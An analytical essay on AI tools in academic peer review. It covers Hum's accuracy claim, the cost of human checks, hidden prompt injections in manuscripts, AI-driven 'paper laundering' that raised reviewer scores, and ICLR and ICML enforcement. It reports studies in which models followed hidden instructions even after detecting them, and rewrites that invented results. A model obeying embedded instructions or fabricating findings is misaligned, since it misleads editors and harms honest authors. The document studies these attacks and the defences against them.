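Alchemist Review, a product of the software company Hum, scores manuscripts on novelty, fit with the journal, rigour and significance. Hum ran it on 558 submitted manuscripts and recorded the editors' first decision on each. Hum reports that editors rejected or redirected 98.7% of the papers that scored below 5 out of 10, and concludes that when the tool marks a paper as a poor fit, "it is almost never wrong".

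Hum sells the tool, and the same post offers publishers a free trial on 50 manuscripts. This commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the number, but Hum leaves out most of what a publisher would need to interpret it.

The most important omission is whether the editors saw the scores before deciding. If they did, some may have rejected papers because the tool scored them low, and the 98.7% would partly measure the tool's influence. Hum says a domain expert still confirms each decision, which is reassuring about how publishers use the product but does not show whether these editors saw the scores first.

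Hum also does not report how many papers the editors rejected overall. Agreement of 98.7% would be impressive if they rejected half of all submissions, but only a small improvement on chance if they rejected 95%, because a tool that picked papers at random would then agree with them 95% of the time.

It also does not report how many papers scored below 5. The 98.7% figure could reflect one exception among 77 low-scoring papers or two among 154. With one exception in 77, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 7%. The tool would also have settled only 14% of the 558 papers, leaving editors to handle the rest as before.

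Redirecting a paper is also different from rejecting it as bad, yet an editor who sends a sound paper to a more suitable journal counts as agreeing with a low score.

Even with all these numbers, agreement with editors would be an imperfect measure of accuracy. All 40 papers in the cardiology study were eventually published, including the 20 that the journal had rejected. When an editor keeps a paper that the tool scores low, the editor may be wrong. The Scientist describes a test by QED Science, a company that scores biology preprints with AI. The company paired high-scoring papers from low-ranking journals with low-scoring papers from high-ranking journals. Experts who did not know where the papers had appeared preferred the high-scoring paper 75% of the time. QED Science also has a product to promote, and a journal's rank is only a rough guide to what its editors thought of a paper. Still,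 the result suggests that the journals are wrong in some of the disagreements.

Conversely, an editor and a tool may both reject an unusual paper for the same bad reason, and Hum's method would count that as a success. So the tool's real error rate could be higher or lower than 1.3%, the share of low-scoring papers that editors kept. Hum could find out more by hiding the scores from editors and then asking independent experts to read a sample of the low-scoring papers, including some that editors rejected.

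### When a check pays for itself

Suppose Hum's figure is right, and only 1.3% of the tool's proposed rejections are wrong. An editor who checked each one would read about 77 papers to find one mistake. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the mistake costs. A check pays when:

(share of flags that are wrong) × (share of those the checker catches) × (cost of a wrong rejection) > cost of the check

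If a ten-minute check catches 90% of wrong rejections and 1.3% of flags are wrong, each check prevents 0.013 × 0.9 = 0.0117 wrong rejections on average. Preventing one wrong rejection therefore takes 10 / 0.0117 ≈ 855 minutes of checking, so checking saves time overall if a wrong rejection wastes more than about 14 hours. If 34% of flags are wrong, as with the invented screening tool described earlier, the threshold falls to about 33 minutes.

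The cardiology figures fall in between. The journal accepted 29% of the papers that the AI would have rejected. But it accepted half the papers in that sample, a higher rate than at most journals. If a journal accepts 20%, and the AI still rejects 25% of the acceptable papers and 60% of the others, about 9% of its rejections would be wrong. This assumes the journal's decisions are correct, which they may not be.

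| Error rate taken from | Share of rejections that are wrong | Cost of a wrong rejection at which a check pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hum, at face value | 1.3% | 14 hours |
| Hum, plausible upper limit with one exception in 77 | 7% | 2.6 hours |
| Cardiology study, adjusted to 20% acceptance | 9% | 2 hours |
| Cardiology study, as sampled | 29% | 38 minutes |
| Invented screening tool | 34% | 33 minutes |

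A wrong rejection takes up less extra reviewer time than it might seem. If the paper goes to another journal, reviewers there will have to read it, but the first journal's reviewers never did, so much of that work has only moved. The main losses are the author's time in preparing a new submission, the delay, and the chance that a good paper is abandoned or ends up somewhere less suitable. These can easily exceed 14 hours for a doctoral student who misses an annual conference, but may not for an author who hears back from a journal within a day and has five similar journals to try.

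Checking would probably be worthwhile at an annual conference even if the tool were as accurate as Hum's headline suggests. A fast journal with many close rivals could reasonably argue for skipping the check, provided it had measured the error rate on its own submissions. If the error rate is 7% or more, skipping a ten-minute check is hard to defend at almost any journal or conference.

The 90% catch rate is optimistic, since people often go along with a machine's judgement. If the checker catches only 45% of wrong rejections, every threshold in the table doubles, and at Hum's error rate checking is worthwhile only if a wrong rejection wastes more than 28 hours. The rule also leaves out sound rejections that the checker wrongly overturns. A venue applying it has to count the author's losses as well as its own, because the venue provides the editor's ten minutes but most of the loss from a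 wrong rejection falls on others.

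## Manipulation: hidden instructions and papers rewritten for AI reviewers

By summer 2025, some authors who suspected a language model would review their work were hiding messages to it in their manuscripts.

### The hidden instructions of 2025

On July 1, 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions for AI reviewers in 17 arXiv papers by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white or microscopic type, which kept human readers from noticing them. arXiv has no peer reviewers, so the authors presumably meant them for the conferences and journals that would receive the same manuscripts.

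The technique is usually called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the reviewer's request and the paper as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish commands from the material it is supposed to evaluate.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for typical phrases six days later and found 18 papers, one more than Nikkei. The hidden instructions were of four types:

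- Ten papers asked for a positive review, in a few cases with no negative points at all.
- Three told the model to recommend acceptance because of the paper's impact, rigour and novelty.
- Two did both.
- Three supplied an outline for the review, with four strengths to stress and some trivial weaknesses to mention.

The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers or among published papers. Eighteen is a minimum, though, because a search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently.

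One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the instruction as a trap for lazy reviewers, arguing that many venues forbid reviewers to use AI, so a reviewer who returns suspiciously glowing praise has been caught breaking the rule.

Lin answers that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for instance by telling the model to review a completely different paper. All 18 papers contained instructions that served their authors. The defence also lets an author gain a good review if nobody notices the instruction, and claim to be testing the reviewer's honesty if somebody does.

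This seems right to me, and the three outlines fit the defence worst. A trap has to make the review look odd, but an outline with a few plausible complaints about formatting makes it look normal, so it would help a lazy reviewer escape notice. An author who wanted to catch reviewers could also have told the editor beforehand. Neutral traps are practical, as the organisers of ICML 2026 later showed by hiding instructions in papers to find reviewers who broke a ban on AI.

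### How far hidden text moves a model

Lin briefly tested the hidden instructions and found that they made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review. Larger tests give little reason to rely on this result.

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, prepared four versions of one urology paper, three with deliberate flaws, and gave them to three small, older models, repeating each condition 30 times. The models nearly always recommended acceptance when the paper contained hidden text, and never without it. A stricter prompt that encouraged criticism did not protect two of the models. The third, GPT-4o mini, stopped recommending acceptance, but it suggested only minor revisions for every version, and the hidden text still raised its scores.

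The hidden text also reduced the share of reviews that caught every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. The reviews would therefore have been less useful even to an editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the criticisms.

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 real manuscripts from cardiology and critical care, half of them already published. In July and August 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 whether to accept each manuscript. They then hid an instruction that pushed the model towards the opposite answer and asked again. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases, or 84%. When the prompt warned the model to disregard any such instruction, the recommendation still changed in 77% of cases, and the researchers conclude that a warning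 does not meaningfully help.

That conclusion needs a qualification because most of the cases tested a manipulation that no author would want. The models had initially accepted most manuscripts, so in 643 of the 720 cases the hidden text pushed them to reject. Only 77 cases tested a push towards acceptance. In those cases, the hidden text changed 58 recommendations (75%) without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. For Claude, the number fell from 15 of 32 to 3. A warning therefore seems to help a fair amount against the manipulation that authors actually attempt, but 77 cases are few, and 40% is still far too high for a system that decides alone.

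The same study found that a model can detect hidden instructions and still follow them. When warned, DeepSeek reported the instruction in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%. An editor who read those reviews would have had a good chance of learning about the manipulation, but software that collected only the recommendations would have missed it.

The broadest test covers 12 models and 898 papers from three past conferences. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, disguised a short instruction as a harmless line of text, so that even a careful reader would see nothing wrong. They then counted how many of the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 now scored 8 or more. The table shows the results for five of the models.

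| Model and release date | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 63% | 71% | 63% |

The newest model in the table is among the most easily manipulated, so a venue cannot assume that upgrading will solve the problem. GPT-5.4's figures are excellent, partly because it scores strictly. It gave around nine in ten papers a score below 8 without any interference, and a rise from 4 to 6 would not count as a successful manipulation. Still, its score rose at all for only 9.5% of the papers, so most of its resistance looks real.

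However, this resistance is to only one instruction. The researchers also tried other wordings on Gemini 3 Flash, and some worked much better than others. An author could test different wordings on GPT-5.4 in a few hours.

Conferences are more likely to use a complete reviewing system than a bare model. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested four such systems on 50 rejected papers containing hidden text. Scores from their own system, built at the company Sakana AI, rose by only 0.26 points on average, but individual changes varied widely. When the researchers read the reviews, they found that the text had strongly influenced all four systems. Their own system detected the text in 8 of the 50 papers and mostly treated it as a severe ethical violation. Harsh scores for those eight presumably offset inflated scores for many of the others, so the small average probably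 understates the text's influence.

None of these tests includes the models released in autumn 2026, which may be more resistant. Results vary so much between models of similar age that a venue would have to test its own system to find out how resistant it is.

### Rewriting a paper to please the reviewer

Hidden instructions are at least easy to ban. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out that ICML 2026 told authors prompt injection would lead to desk rejection, but allowed them to use language models to help write their papers. The researchers wanted to know how much an author could gain by rewriting alone.

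Researchers had an AI reviewer assess 60 random papers from ICLR 2026. They then gave each paper and its review to a language model and asked it, in a single request, to rewrite the paper for a higher score. The rewritten paper went back to an AI reviewer without anyone checking or correcting it. The researchers call this paper laundering, and it cost about $0.25 per paper.

The experiment tested 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (those two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's. The GPT reviewers tended to score the rewritten papers more favorably than Claude did, which fits earlier evidence that models prefer text from their own family.

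No one had run a new experiment, so the papers contained no new science, but the changes may not have been only cosmetic. The researchers inspected five papers that had gained at least a point. Most changes were to style, such as a more confident abstract or a longer list of contributions. But one paper now had a section of invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. Invented results break every venue's rules. An author who read the rewritten paper and removed these additions would have broken no rules, but the study does not measure how much of the 0.45 gain would remain.

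Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, similarly object that the prompts allowed and perhaps encouraged substantial revisions. They repeated the experiment under tighter conditions on 984 submissions to the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as both reviewer and editor for ten rounds, and an automated check blocked any edit outside a permitted list. With cosmetic edits only, 36% of scores rose, 42% stayed the same and 22% fell.

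The 36% overstates the effect, since AI scores also vary between runs for no good reason. Subtracting the falls leaves a net 14%, a modest advantage. But an author can discard versions that score worse, so someone who keeps the best of ten drafts will do better than the average suggests. Part of that gain will be luck that does not carry over to the venue's own review.

Rewriting the abstract alone can raise a paper's rating from an AI reviewer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had a language model rephrase the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by people and half by AI, and left the rest of each paper unchanged. Ratings rose significantly for about 38% of the papers. Among those papers, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini.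 The process took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

More than half of the papers that the AI had clearly rejected gained significantly, compared with less than 30% of the borderline ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to automate only the obvious rejections. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because papers at the bottom have more room to rise and some will have started there through bad luck.

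The 38% also needs discounting, because a paper counted as a success if any of three rephrasing strategies produced a significant rise, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Chance alone could therefore produce successes for up to 14% of the papers. The researchers also tried one strategy on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. It worked on 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash and on 5% (one paper) with GPT-5.4 mini, which is the rate expected by chance. The effect may be weaker because the abstract is a much smaller part of these longer papers, but there is still little evidence that rephrasing works on journal papers.

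It is not obvious why wording affects a model's scores so much. The rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals by the researchers' measure, and the scores for the science itself (soundness and contribution) rose more than the score for presentation.

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an explanation. The study changed one feature at a time in submissions to ICLR 2025 and found that two AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, marked down cautious writing, and were swayed by confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. The finding about caution is hard to reconcile with Baumann's laundered papers, which scored higher even though the rewriting added hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" 78% more often than it removed them. The rewriting also added emphatic words 45% more often than it removed them, and these may have mattered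 more. I would not put much weight on any single account of what raises AI reviewers' scores.

Whether half a point matters depends on how a venue uses the score. With a fixed cut-off, it lifts some weak papers above the threshold. If the venue instead passes a set share, such as the top 30%, and everyone rewrites, the gains mostly cancel out, but any author who doesn't rewrite falls behind. Authors have a reason to rewrite in both cases. Baumann and colleagues found that the laundered papers also became more alike in their abstracts and introductions, so the rewriting may be bad for readers too.

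### When AI reviewers agree

Using several models would defeat this kind of manipulation only if they made different mistakes, but their mistakes seem rather similar.

The scores that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between pairs of human reviewers was 0.14 on the same papers and 0.18 across the whole conference. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike in wording and content than human reviews were. Some of the AI remarks were stock phrases. For more than a fifth of the papers, Claude's reviews included some version of the question "How does the method handle this particular case?"

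Part of this similarity comes from the experiment, because all the AI reviewers had the same instructions. Baumann and colleagues therefore also examined all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which an AI-text detector had labelled 21% as fully machine-written. Those reviews were only slightly more alike than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467.

Agreement between reviewers is not a problem if they agree because they are right. The researchers note that the AI scores correlated only weakly with human ones, at 0.15. But human reviewers correlated just as weakly with one another, so the models predicted a given person's score about as well as another person would. Manipulation that carries over between models is more worrying. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that abstracts rephrased for one model often raised another model's scores too. This happened less frequently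 than with the first model, but the increases were similar in size.

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human or AI reviewers' scores better predicted the conference's decisions. For the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, they averaged the human and AI scores separately. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

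Out of 100 such pairs, the average human score would put about 82 in the right order (0.822), and the average AI score about 71 (0.710).

This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. ICLR's area chairs based their decisions largely on human scores, so those scores were bound to predict the decisions well. The AI-written reviews were also official and presumably had some influence, but people wrote most of the reviews, so the human average will often have included more scores. An average of three scores usually predicts better than a single score, even if each is equally good.

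The AI scores come from reviews that conference reviewers submitted and that a detector labelled as machine-written. Some of those reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and used a chatbot only for the text. The comparison is weak evidence of how a venue's own carefully designed system would perform. A fairer test would have a new panel of experts judge the papers without seeing either set of scores, then check which set agreed better with the panel's verdict.

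### What the defences can catch

Hidden text makes the words in a file differ from the words on the page. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI reviewers, describes PhantomLint, a detector that looks for such mismatches and then checks whether the hidden words are an instruction. The second step is important because files can contain invisible text for innocent reasons, such as figure descriptions for blind readers.

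A venue can also give the model only what a person would see. Teo and colleagues partly credit their system's eight detections to its receiving each page as an image as well as text. Dropping the text altogether would be safer against hidden instructions, but AAAI's organisers found that their model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. A reasonable compromise is to run text recognition on page images and give the model the output. Invisible words would then never reach the model, and neither would a disguised instruction like the one in the 12-model test, because only the harmless line shows on the page.

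Other software detects instructions by their content. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) describes a filter that splits a manuscript into chunks and searches them for malicious instructions, and it reports no false positives. That is encouraging, but papers about prompt injection are an obvious risk for false positives because they quote such instructions openly.

If an instruction gets through, the venue has to rely on the model to ignore it. The simplest defense is to tell the model to treat the paper as data and follow no instructions in it. The medical experiment suggests that this stops roughly half of the attempts that would otherwise push the model towards acceptance.

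Splitting the judgement into smaller questions may work better. *RubricReviewer* (2026) describes a system that answers many narrow questions about a paper, each tied to specific content, before it produces a rating. When the researchers inserted an instruction to recommend acceptance, the average rating rose by 0.02, compared with 0.10 to 1.03 for the other systems they tested. Dozens of small checks are harder to sway with one sentence than a single overall verdict is. But the researchers used one fixed instruction, and a more determined author could write instructions that target the individual questions.

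Defenses against hidden instructions don't stop authors from rewriting a paper to appeal to an AI reviewer. A rephrased abstract is visible to everyone and contains no command to remove or ignore, and the wording that sways the model is part of the text it has to assess. AI-text detectors don't help much either, because they can't distinguish an author who used a model to fix grammar, which most venues allow, from one who used it to raise a score.

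Keeping the prompts secret, as AAAI did, gives some protection. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that their rephrased abstracts succeeded less often when the venue's model or prompt differed from the one the author had practised on, but the successful ones gained nearly as much as they did without that difference. The private second review that King and Worthington proposed after the Harvard comparison would have the same limited benefit.

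Narrow questions seem more promising, because rewriting can make a result sound important but cannot easily change whether the paper reports a control group or how many datasets it used, unless the author lies. Nobody in these studies tested this on rewritten papers, so it remains a guess. A venue worried about rewritten abstracts could also score each paper with and without its abstract and have someone check those with large differences, though this would not help if the author had rewritten the whole paper.

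Baumann and colleagues argue that a venue should test its system against manipulation before letting it influence decisions. For example, a conference could take 200 papers it rejected the previous year, have a model rewrite them for about $50 at the price in the study, and count how many cross its cut-off. It should also run the original papers through the system twice, since some would cross by chance even without being rewritten.

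### When a human sign-off helps

Human sign-off usually means confirming rejections, which doesn't catch manipulated papers that the model passes. Suppose a conference lets a model reject papers before full review, and an editor confirms each rejection. The conference receives 100 weak papers containing hidden instructions, all of which the model would otherwise have rejected. About 65 pass if the model is as easily swayed as Gemini 3 Flash, and about two if it is as resistant as GPT-5.4. The editor reads only the remaining 35 or 98 and agrees that they are weak, but doesn't see any of the papers that the manipulation helped.

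In this example, the choice of model matters far more than the sign-off. Checking every file for hidden text would also matter far more, and it takes almost no effort and covers papers that pass as well as those that are rejected. Once software has found hidden text, a human editor is very useful, because they can read it in a few seconds and will rarely have trouble telling an order to praise the paper from a leftover caption. Few other integrity flags are so easy to confirm. It is harder to establish who put the instruction there and whether the coauthors knew, so the editor has to ask them.

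An editor who also checks some of the accepted papers can catch manipulation that the software missed, but only by reading the manuscripts themselves. Hidden text has no effect on people, so an editor who opens a manipulated paper sees an ordinary weak paper and wonders why the model praised it. An editor who reads only the manipulated review, which may leave out the most serious flaws, has no reason to doubt it. Signing off on that basis would offer hardly any protection, however many cases the editor examined.

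Reading a random 5% of the papers that passed would turn up about three of the 65 papers. Finding three bad papers with glowing AI reviews should prompt the program chairs to check the rest.

Rewritten papers are harder for an editor to spot than hidden instructions, because the editor reads the same improved abstract as the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that a rewrite would not change how experts judge the science. That is more plausible for specialists who read the whole paper than for an editor with ten minutes, who may read little beyond the abstract and introduction. The researchers warn that inflated AI reviews could also sway area chairs, but they report no experiment on this in the main text.

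Checking rejections helps against rewriting in one way, by protecting authors who don't do it. If a venue passes a fixed share of papers and many authors polish theirs for the model, some sound but plainly written papers will be rejected. An editor who reads the rejections can reinstate them.

Human reviewers may still stop a paper that wrongly passes screening, but some of them use chatbots as well. If the 21% figure for ICLR 2026 is about right, a paper with four reviewers has roughly a 60% chance of getting at least one fully machine-written review, assuming such reviews are spread evenly across papers. A hidden instruction that got past the screening model could work again on a reviewer's chatbot, and the area chair would see what looked like independent support for the paper. A venue that relies on reviewers to catch screening mistakes should therefore also strip hidden text from the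 copies it sends them.

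## ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026: automated flags checked by people before rejection

An editor can confirm hidden text in seconds, but confirming that a reference is invented takes longer because the work may exist under a slightly different title. A search usually shows whether the work exists. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, relied on such searches in 2026 when it rejected papers for citing nonexistent works. Authors could use language models if they disclosed it, but they remained responsible for the results, and ICLR treated invented references as a breach of its code of ethics.

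### Invented references at ICLR

ICLR used software that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search. The software flagged any reference it could not find. Such failures often have innocent explanations. For example, authors may translate a cited paper's non-English title into English, while the databases list the paper under a different title.

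ICLR calls the tool's false positive rate significant but gives no figure. GPTZero, the company whose reference checker AAAI-26 tried on its AI reviews, has published figures for its own tool. In December 2025 it scanned 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and flagged 90. People checked the flags and confirmed at least one invented reference in 50 of those papers, so 44% of the flagged papers were false positives. ICLR has not named the tool it used, which may have had a quite different error rate.

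Because of the false alarms, ICLR had area chairs check the flags first. The program chairs then checked every flagged reference themselves, so at least three people saw each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected papers only after these checks confirmed that they contained invented references, and it opened an appeal channel for any remaining mistakes.

The second and third readings take far more time per paper saved than the first. Suppose 44 of every 100 flagged papers are clean, as in GPTZero's sample, and each reading takes ten minutes and clears 90% of the clean papers that are left. The area chairs would clear about 40 papers in 17 hours, or 25 minutes per paper saved. Two more readings of all 100 papers would take another 33 hours and clear the remaining four, at about eight hours each. Eight hours is still reasonable at an annual conference, where a wrong rejection can easily set the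 authors back by more than that. Having the program chairs read every flagged paper also evens out differences between area chairs, some of whom will be quicker than others to call a sloppy reference an invented one.

The search shows that a cited work does not exist, but not how it got into the bibliography. A language model may have made it up, or the authors may have copied it from someone else's reference list. Authors are responsible for their references either way, so the checkers only had to determine whether the work existed.

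ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions, or 4%. This total covers all procedural and content violations. ICLR does not give a separate count for references, but says they partly explain an unusually high rate. The total is also uncertain, because ICLR gives conflicting figures in a later post about its 2027 rules. There it reports that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, and that it desk-rejected a quarter of those, which would be nearly 1,000 papers from that group alone. The later figure presumably includes papers rejected for their format, which the 779 excludes.

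GPTZero's checkers found invented references in 17% of their sample, which is hard to reconcile with 4% for all violations combined. The sample may have been unusual, ICLR may have demanded stronger proof, and some of the offending papers may have been among the 5,042 that authors withdrew. But ICLR's tool may also have missed many cases, which people checking only its flags would not have found.

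The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had this problem at its 2026 conference. Reviewers spotted many non-existent references, and those papers were desk-rejected. The organisers later ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. ACL says it could use the automated system at that point because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Program chairs and senior area chairs (who supervise the area chairs) confirmed each flagged reference, and ACL then rejected the papers, although some authors might already have booked their travel. It later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

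A check at submission would have spared the reviewers much of this work. The reviewing system for ACL's conferences now has one, and people confirm its flags too. According to Reiter, authors can also lose their other submissions over a confirmed case, which makes a careful manual check more important.

### AI-text detectors at ICLR

ICLR also ran AI-text detectors on all submissions and told area chairs which papers seemed to contain a lot of machine-written text. Extensive undisclosed use of a language model was grounds for rejection, but in a post during the reviewing period, ICLR promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. By contrast, the NeurIPS position-paper track rejected papers by detector score.

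ICLR handled reviews in much the same way. It received over 76,000, far too many for the organisers to read, so it ran two detectors on them and emailed the area chair when both labelled a review as entirely machine-written. Area chairs were to treat the label as one sign of a poor review, like extreme brevity. ICLR said it would drop reviewers from future conferences if area chairs repeatedly marked their reviews as low quality.

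Detectors rarely mislabel text that people wrote without AI. The company Pangram, whose scan produced the 21% figure for fully machine-written ICLR reviews, also ran its detector on more than 10,000 reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the detector labelled none of these as fully AI-generated and 12 as partly so. Given no errors of the first kind in 10,000 reviews, the detector probably mislabels fewer than 0.03% of human-written reviews as fully AI-generated, or at most about 23 reviews at ICLR's scale.

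Reviewers now often write their own review and ask a chatbot to improve the English. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often labelled such polished reviews as machine-written. These errors could lead to hundreds of false accusations at a large conference.

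ICLR did not want to punish reviewers for polishing their reviews if their judgements were sound. Area chairs therefore had to decide whether a flagged review was any good, which the detector did not assess. An area chair who knows the paper can judge this fairly well, and can leave a polished but thoughtful review alone. This made more work for area chairs, who were already overloaded. A leak of reviewers' and authors' identities had forced ICLR to reassign all its papers to new area chairs partway through the discussion.

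### Hidden phrases at ICML

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wanted to prove that a reviewer had used a language model, regardless of the review's quality. The check was on reviewers' conduct, but it led ICML to reject papers. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified author from each submission as its reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's papers in return. If that person breaks the rules, ICML can reject the submission.

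Reviewers worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models entirely. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, reports that they assigned the conservative policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

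To find reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

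The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage over a detector is that its error rate does not depend on how people write. A detector may repeatedly flag a reviewer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, but if the organisers choose the phrases at random, no writing style makes a match likely.

However, the set of possible phrases has to be very large. Rao and colleagues also tried dictating a review's opening words, with 1,200 possible versions. A person could use the right version by accident in up to one in 1,200 reviews. ICML had about 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, so this could have produced as many as 44 false accusations.

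Two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 make about 14 billion possible pairs. Suppose a human-written review happens to contain eight of these phrases, which make 28 pairs. The chance that one of them is the pair assigned to the paper under review is 28 in 14 billion, or about 1 in 500 million. Over 53,000 reviews, the chance of even one false match is roughly 1 in 10,000, the same figure the organisers calculated for the whole set of reviews.

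ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML desk-rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. No papers were rejected because of the other 108 reviewers, since no active submission depended on them. ICML deleted all the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

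The scheme was precise but missed most violations. Agarwal and colleagues admit that it was easy to get around, especially since people knew about it for almost the whole reviewing period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other measures, an anonymous survey after the conference and Pangram's detector, which the researchers ran on samples of reviews. The table's last row covers reviewers whom the researchers randomly assigned to a policy.

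| Sign of language-model use | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Review contained both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewer admitted some use in the survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Detector labelled the review wholly or partly machine-written | 52% | 65% |

The survey left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, more than 2,300 others broke it, or four to five for each one caught. The true number could be higher, because some people will not admit a violation even anonymously. But the most common uses across the survey were polishing text and understanding the paper, and many such uses would never put a hidden phrase into a review.

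Nearly 1,000 reviews under the permissive policy also contained both phrases, and ICML took no action on them. Those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a chatbot and ask it to polish their text, so the phrases might have entered an honest review. The phrases were therefore little evidence of a violation, although they proved one under the other policy.

### What each human check was for

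At ICLR, the software produced many wrong flags that people had to remove. At ICML, chance should have produced almost no wrong flags, but someone still inspected all 795 reviews. In the argmin blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a machine-learning blogger mocks this as a poor use of human labour.

At two minutes per review, checking 795 reviews takes about 26 hours. That would be absurd if the check only guarded against coincidental matches, which have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at all, but it also protects reviewers who notice the hidden text and mention it. Such a reviewer might write, "This PDF contains an instruction to use the following two phrases", and quote both. Without a human check, ICML would treat this warning as proof of misconduct and might reject the reviewer's own paper.

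The organisers had people look specifically for this mistake, which is easy to recognise because the sentence around the phrases shows whether the reviewer is quoting them. If even one of the 795 reviews was such a case, the check was worthwhile as long as a wrong rejection does more harm than the loss of 26 hours of work, counting the delay to all the paper's authors. The organisers could have reduced the work further by using software to pick out flagged reviews that contained words like "hidden" or "prompt", though a person would still have had to read any that used other words.

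The checkers could confirm that the phrases were there and that the reviewer had not simply quoted them, but not how much of the review the model had written or whether the reviewer had read the paper. Agarwal and colleagues accept this and say they make no judgement about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. ICML's rule banned any use of a model, so the checkers did not need to answer these questions, but the same check would be inadequate for a rule against careless reviewing.

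Area chairs had little part in this process at ICML. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, describes handling 16 papers, one of which was rejected this way. Area chairs could not see which policy applied to each paper, so one who suspected a chatbot had written a review could not easily tell whether a rule had been broken. At ICLR they were the first human safeguard, but at ICML they mostly had to deal with the consequences, such as replacing deleted reviews. Some rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and that work was wasted.

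### Trust, and co-authors who did nothing wrong

Agarwal and colleagues present enforcement as a way to protect trust. They hope strong action against people who broke a rule they had agreed to will remind researchers how much peer review depends on trust. They also thank the reviewers who wrote in to admit what they had done. Critics object that planting traps treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair and worked on the original method, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support".

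The survey only partly supports Shah. Several respondents praised the scheme, but some of them also called it already obsolete, because reviewers and newer models could avoid the trap. Many wanted conferences to judge reviewers by the quality of their reviews instead. Kamath, Gorman and Emerson (2026) write in *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To* that ICML's organisers replied to reactions to the hidden instructions only on social media. The conference's official posts therefore contain little of the exchange.

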